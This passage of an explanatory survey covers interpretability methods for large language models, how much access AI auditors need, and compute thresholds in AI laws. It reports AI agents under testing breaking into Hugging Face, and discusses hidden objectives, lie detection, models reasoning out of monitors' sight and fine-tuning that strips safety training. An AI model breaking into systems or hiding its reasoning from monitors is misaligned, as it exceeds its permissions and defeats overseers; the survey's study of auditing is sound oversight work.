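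*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) combined features with circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model whose size is also unpublished. Anthropic's researchers trained 30 million features, spread across all the layers, to substitute for the model's feed-forward neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak connections, grouped related features by hand and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

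One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check that the original model worked the same way, the team suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

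The method also showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were often active before it had written the first word of the second line. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined.

Lindsey and colleagues, who had invented the method, roughly estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They included "error nodes" for the activity that the substitute failed to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. Unlike the GPT-2 study, which had explained attention, the graphs took the original model's attention patterns as given, so they could show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

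### Putting activations into words

Feature lists and attribution graphs are hard to read without training. In 2026 Anthropic tried having the model describe its own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on three models up to Claude Opus 4.6, all of unpublished size.

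The method uses two copies of the model. One writes a short description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both copies first trained on summaries of the text that the activations came from, after which they could recover 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to a more accurate reconstruction, and the figure rose to between 60 and 80%.

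The descriptions helped to solve a practical problem with an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

The researchers also repeated the rabbit experiment. They edited a description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned both versions back into activations and used the difference to push the model towards the new rhyme. This worked about half the time.

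The main weakness is that the descriptions contain invented details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king who never appears in it. Training only requires a description to help rebuild the activations, so the description need not be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim repeated over several neighbouring tokens is more reliable. They therefore used the descriptions to find leads, which they checked with other methods. Besides the unexplained variance, the method reads only one layer and describes what is represented there, without showing how the model computed it.

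A tool from July 2026 converts any list of activations into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to use, rather than a free-form description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model of undisclosed size. To build the tool, the researchers measure how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the probability of every token in the vocabulary, now or later in the text, and average this over a thousand prompts.

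When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed this kind of activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so the words reflect something the model uses. But the basic method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and it cannot detect most of the model's features. Its results for the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

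### Does size make a network harder to read?

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives several reasons to expect trouble above about 70 billion parameters. Larger models have many more possible connections between their parts, each output depends on more heads, and superposition may be more severe, though this last point is a hypothesis. GPT-2 small, for example, has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, while Chinchilla has about 13 million. Chinchilla therefore has nearly 1,400 times as many possible connections to check, with only about 560 times as many parameters.

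*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a further difficulty with mixture-of-experts models. If a researcher changes an activation in one layer, the model may select different experts in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the change itself from those of the different experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses six of 384 experts for each token, which allows about 4 trillion combinations in a single layer. The survey also notes that building the kind of substitute used for attribution graphs can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with only 9 billion parameters.

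The opposing argument is that a small network has room only for crude, overlapping concepts, while a large one can learn the concepts people use. Anthropic's results partly fit this. Its earlier study of a one-layer model concentrated on features tied to particular kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, whereas many features in Claude 3 Sonnet represented an idea in several languages and in pictures. But the later study also used far more features, and a label such as "deception" is harder to check than "Arabic script".

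A fair test would apply one method to models that differ only in size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes close. It reports on models trained over a thousandfold range of compute, and all four of its measures of interpretability improved as compute increased. The trend also held for a model with 8 billion parameters. However, these models had an unusual design that makes them represent recognisable concepts. The result shows that developers can build readable models at that size, but it gives little evidence about GPT-5.5 or Claude, which were not designed to be readable.

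There is better evidence that capable models can help with the work. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus judge how well roughly a thousand examples matched each of several features, which would take a person days. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. Such automation weakens the argument that large networks contain too much to read. It doesn't help with parts of the network that no current method captures, and a model that invents details can produce wrong labels just as quickly.

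Researchers still disagree about how tiny networks work, so size can't be the whole problem. Barez and colleagues describe several attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a type of problem in abstract algebra. A 2023 paper gave an account of the algorithm, a 2024 paper argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) also blame the field's habits. Researchers get more credit for building the next model than for understanding the current one, and they lose interest in a model once another outperforms it, even if millions of people still use it.

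Size seems to limit how complete an explanation can be more than whether researchers can find one. Every method from 2024 onwards produced real discoveries in commercial models but left a large part unexplained. That gap matters most when researchers are checking whether something is absent. If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, the mechanism could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of the model they examined and to back up their analysis with tests of the model's behaviour.

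With reasoning models, it has been easier to read the steps the model writes out before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace what people learned from reading models' reasoning.

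## 2024 to 2026: how much access an auditor needs

An AI audit checks whether a model, or the company behind it, meets a standard or matches the developer's claims. An auditor can do this without a complete explanation of the network, but some findings require access to more than the model's answers. The developer of a closed model decides how much access outsiders get.

### Why someone else's foundation model is harder to test

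The owner of the digit classifier can run it on 10,000 new images and get a good estimate of its error rate. The classifier performs only one task, its parameters stay the same after the test, and its owner can test it as often as necessary.

A foundation model has no fixed set of uses, so an auditor can test only those that somebody has thought of. Other companies also build the model into larger systems. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The software adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classification service labels the case a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. An audit of the language model alone would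 find nothing wrong, because its reply made sense given the input. Each company involved typically sees only the part it controls, so perhaps none could find the cause.

The model can also change after the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Even if the weights stay the same, a company can rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. Companies also run many versions at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for one version may not apply to the others.

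Finally, a model's owner can refuse access. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, white-box access covers everything inside the model, and grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model.

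| Access | What it can help an auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model does something harmful on the inputs tried |
| Token probabilities | How likely an answer is, even if it rarely appears |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings back an ability that safety training had hidden |
| Internal activity | Whether the model represents something that its answers don't show |
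| Weights | How the model holds up against the strongest known attacks |
| Training data | Whether the data contained test questions, or private or illegal material |
| Documents and logs | What the developer knew, tested and decided |

More of one kind of access doesn't always include the others, as open-weight releases without training data show.

Token probabilities help most with rare answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks the question 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the API returns token probabilities, a single query can reveal that the answer has a 0.01% chance of appearing.

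Fine-tuning matters to auditors because safety training may suppress an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned it to test whether an attacker could push it past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed their methods and made 17 recommendations. The review was narrow in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for what it published.

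Internal activity can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Trying prompts may turn up examples, but finding none proves little. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish users who said they were conservative from those who said they were liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably hasn't kept the information it would need to tailor its answers. That is better evidence than a lack of examples, though a better classifier might still succeed.

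An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. Training uses gradients in much the same way to adjust the parameters. Researchers developed some of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on open models with this method, then trying them on the closed ones.

Documents let a reviewer judge the developer's reasoning. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from its models and found the evidence clear and reasonably complete. But METR thought the report's claim that Claude Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks was too vague about which tasks it covered, so some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. METR could not have found this weakness in the argument by querying the model.

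### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone isn't enough for an audit, mainly because auditors can find failures by querying a model but can't rule them out. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, and may never find the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, such as the one in the data-poisoning experiment described earlier.

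Black-box tests also examine the product only as a whole, so an auditor can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the company could later remove. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

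Others have defended black-box testing. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit, and point out that it gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Weights alone wouldn't show how a product behaves with its filters and instructions in place. They leave open when an auditor needs more, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

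Casper and colleagues base their case on many separate studies and don't measure how much each kind of access would improve the same audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions a more direct comparison, an auditing game from 2025. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result alone doesn't show which made the difference.

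### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues studied this question by simulating audits in which the auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained for the task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its number of parameters, which they used as their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

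| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

The small classifiers had fewer than 900 parameters each, less than a hundredth as many as the digit classifier. The language models were open-weight, came from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

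**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups of people:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

Access to the models' hidden layers cut the average error here by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a more precise estimate mainly needs more queries. Suppose the auditor uses half the queries on each group and compares the average outputs, and the model outputs yes for about half of each group. The standard error of the estimate is then 1 ÷ √n for n queries, or 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100.

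**Manipulated answers.** In this task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. For example, a lender whose model would reject an applicant might send back the model's response to a similar applicant whom it would accept. The probe has to detect whether the response belongs to the query.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries.

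Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, though it includes results from the smallest probes and the fewest queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

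For the language models, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. The models had judged whether statements were true after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and reply but not the instruction.

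The table gives average AUROC, with one hidden layer meaning the one nearest the output.

| Replies available to the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the probe's score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 replies. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral.

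An auditor without internal access can therefore partly compensate with more data. For detecting lies, analyzing thirty times as many replies worked almost as well as seeing one hidden layer, and on Mistral more data could fully replace the missing layers. Fairness audits barely needed internal access. But no amount of data or computing power helped detect manipulated answers from yes-or-no predictions alone.

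The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and 3,000 replies, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model lied by answering differently under pressure than under neutral conditions. On this test, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data often made such results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie, which may be absent from real deception. An auditor who reported the 0.99 would make the detectors seem more reliable than they are.

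Some things are also easier in a simulated audit than in a real one. The researchers knew the right answers and, for the first two tasks, could train their probes on more than a thousand similar models. They also plotted the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The dishonest developer in the experiment sent real internal activity from the wrong input, and a developer who made up the activity might be easier or harder to catch. The experiment didn't cover fine-tuning, training data or documents.

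The results count against a single access rule for every audit. An auditor checking for discrimination may do better to ask for more queries rather than internal access. The manipulation test gives the best reason to ask for internal access, because an auditor who sees only answers has to trust the company to send the real ones. But the test used very small networks, and nobody has shown that the same probes would work on a model the size of GPT-5.5.

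### What outside investigators got in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms unusually clearly.

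They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six were close to ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI requested the other. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

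The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for data and often got it. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its API, worth about $400,000. They used it to run AI agents that sorted through the data, because there was far too much to read by hand. Those agents used one of the models involved in the break-in, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

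OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what was noted in the report. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

The investigators therefore had excellent access to logs and almost none to the main model. They could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the model under different conditions to see whether it would behave that way again. Their access also depended on OpenAI's willingness to grant it.

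An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies again approved which non-public details the report could include.

Ordinary pre-release tests are often more limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. That may be enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed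 ones.

### Why companies refuse access

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets, personal information in training data and logs, and the model's weights. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Even with partial access, researchers have used token probabilities to work out a model's width. Charnock and colleagues add that auditors who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising them takes staff time.

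These are real risks, but companies already accept similar ones. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit from one another, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what auditors publish because findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). This is harder to resolve than the risk of theft, because a locked room can stop an auditor from copying the weights but leaves open who decides what goes into the report.

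### Secure access and levels of assurance

Auditors can reduce the risk of theft by working at the developer's offices on its equipment. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Alternatively, the developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers and return only the results. The developer would have to check which results are safe to return, because some combinations of weights and internal activity would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

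Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, could hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much they can trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

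| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal activity, documents, logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and company decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
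| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

At level 1, an auditor with three weeks of API access might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release rules. Level 2 also includes checking that the audited model is the one the public uses, which partly addresses the drift problem.

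Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI developers, and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Their cost estimates may prove low. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of API credits in six days, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost.

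### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, comes too late. A company may have used a dangerous model internally for months before then, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, supports this argument. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also stands to benefit from the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

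Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for public disclosure of the access they are given. It also says that AI companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. The demand for editorial control conflicts directly with what Reuters says Anthropic and OpenAI wanted.

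OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) welcomed the choice of organisations but wrote that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a separate White House accord, and Mowshowitz thought this claim plausible.

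*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the evaluators are independent at all. Many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds work on catastrophic AI risks, and people move between these organisations and AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Evaluators who share funders and former employers may also share blind spots, though such ties don't show that any finding is wrong. The letter's rules on ownership and payment wouldn't exclude these ties, but the letter does ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before people move between industry and auditing.

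### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers outside these arrangements can still test a closed model through its API, but the company's terms of use may restrict what they can do. Rules against misuse can also apply to researchers who try to make a model produce dangerous answers so they can report the problem. Brundage and colleagues write that researchers may avoid such work, or keep quiet about what they find, because they fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

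One proposal is a "safe harbour", a promise from companies or a rule in law that would protect people who test in good faith. Researchers would have to report problems responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive information. Software companies already have similar policies for people who report security flaws.

Professional auditors face another legal risk, which is that a company could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where an independent check would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection for them too, but warn against rules so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable if an audited system caused harm.

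## 2023 to 2026: how laws draw lines by size

Most of the audits described so far happened because a company agreed to them. A law can make testing or disclosure compulsory, but legislators must then define which models it covers. Bommasani and colleagues defined foundation models in 2021 without specifying a size. Since 2023, governments have borrowed their wording and added numerical thresholds, usually for training compute.

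### From a research term to a legal one

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The definition begins much like the Stanford one, with a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that people can use in a wide range of contexts. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, and it must either perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it does.

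Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

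President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new administration's approach as a sharp departure, aimed at winning a race with China and removing rules it considered burdensome.

The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act used the term "foundation model", but the final Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

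The Parliament's discarded wording reappeared in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same three conditions. Neither definition mentions parameters. Size matters only in the definition of a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

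New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute to distil them. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December follows California's law more closely. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law and term | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
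|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110: dual-use foundation model | Tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities; 10²⁶ operations for reporting | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: the same, with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force since August 2025 |
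| California SB 53: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; larger developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also depend on revenue and AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, outside assessment of the largest developers | Bill before Congress |

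### How the EU scheme works

The AI Act defines general-purpose models without a compute threshold, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This threshold roughly matches the Act's preamble, under which a model with a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. By the rule of six, training a billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP.

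The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. The guidelines exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only play chess or forecast the weather, because it is too narrow. BERT was one of the Stanford report's main examples of a foundation model, but its training took far less than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would qualify.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

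The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, its number of business users or other evidence of its impact. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

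The estimates in earlier sections put Apertus, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between the lower and upper lines. Mistral Large 4, at about 1.6 × 10²⁵, is probably above both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, just short of the upper line, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. Just over 3% more computation would take V4-Pro over the line, and developers' own estimates may be wrong by up to 30%.

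These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

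### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

If a small company used 10²² FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model, the compute would cost about $10,000, at the chip speed assumed earlier for Mistral Large 4 and a rental price of $2.90 an hour. That is enough compute to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 24 times what the small company used.

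If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

Fine-tuning with 10²² FLOP can't make the company a provider of a general-purpose model under these criteria, whichever model it starts from. That amount would exceed a third of the original compute only if the original training took less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the total would then be less than 4 × 10²², below the 10²³ threshold.

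A company that crossed the one-third line for an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document only its own changes, including any new training data.

California counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, but SB 53 places its duties on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The small company used a ten-thousandth of that amount. The New York law and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the company either, because it is far too small. Even California's stricter *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning only when it cost more than $10 million, a thousand times the cost in this example.

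The company would therefore have no duties as a model developer under any of these laws, but it could still have duties because of how it used the model. For example, if it sold the resulting product in Europe for screening job applicants, the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses would cover it once those rules apply.

This outcome is reasonable if the company only wanted the model to handle legal vocabulary. It is less reassuring if the fine-tuning removed the model's safety training. Casper and colleagues found that a small number of harmful examples can be enough to do this. The one-third rule measures how much work went into a change, but a dangerous change may take very little work.

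### The case for compute thresholds

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training, because they have to reserve chips. A regulator can therefore identify a model early and require tests before anyone uses it. Test scores come later and depend on which tests people choose and how the developer sets up the model. Compute is also a single number that an inspector with access to a company's records could check against the chips it used and how long they ran.

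At the price and speed in the fine-tuning example, chip time costs about $100,000 for 10²³ FLOP, $10 million for 10²⁵ and $100 million for 10²⁶, so a university group or start-up is unlikely to cross the highest line by accident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes setting the line this high as a deliberate choice to regulate systems that could endanger society without burdening everyone else.

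More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model when the methods stay the same, so compute is a useful warning even though it can't show which abilities a model will have. A group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at Newsom's request, and it helped shape SB 53. The report considered training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

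Epoch AI's counts support part of this case. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, few enough for a regulator to deal with. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected other major companies to cross that threshold soon.

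### The case against them

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and little over two years later Epoch AI had counted more than 30. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold that once covered only the leading model can soon include models of no special interest.

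Better methods cause the opposite problem, because a more efficient developer can reach the same ability with less compute. For example, training a model on 20 tokens per parameter, rather than following older advice, gave the same predicted loss with about a quarter of the compute. Two equally capable models could therefore take 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and only the first would count as a frontier model under California law.

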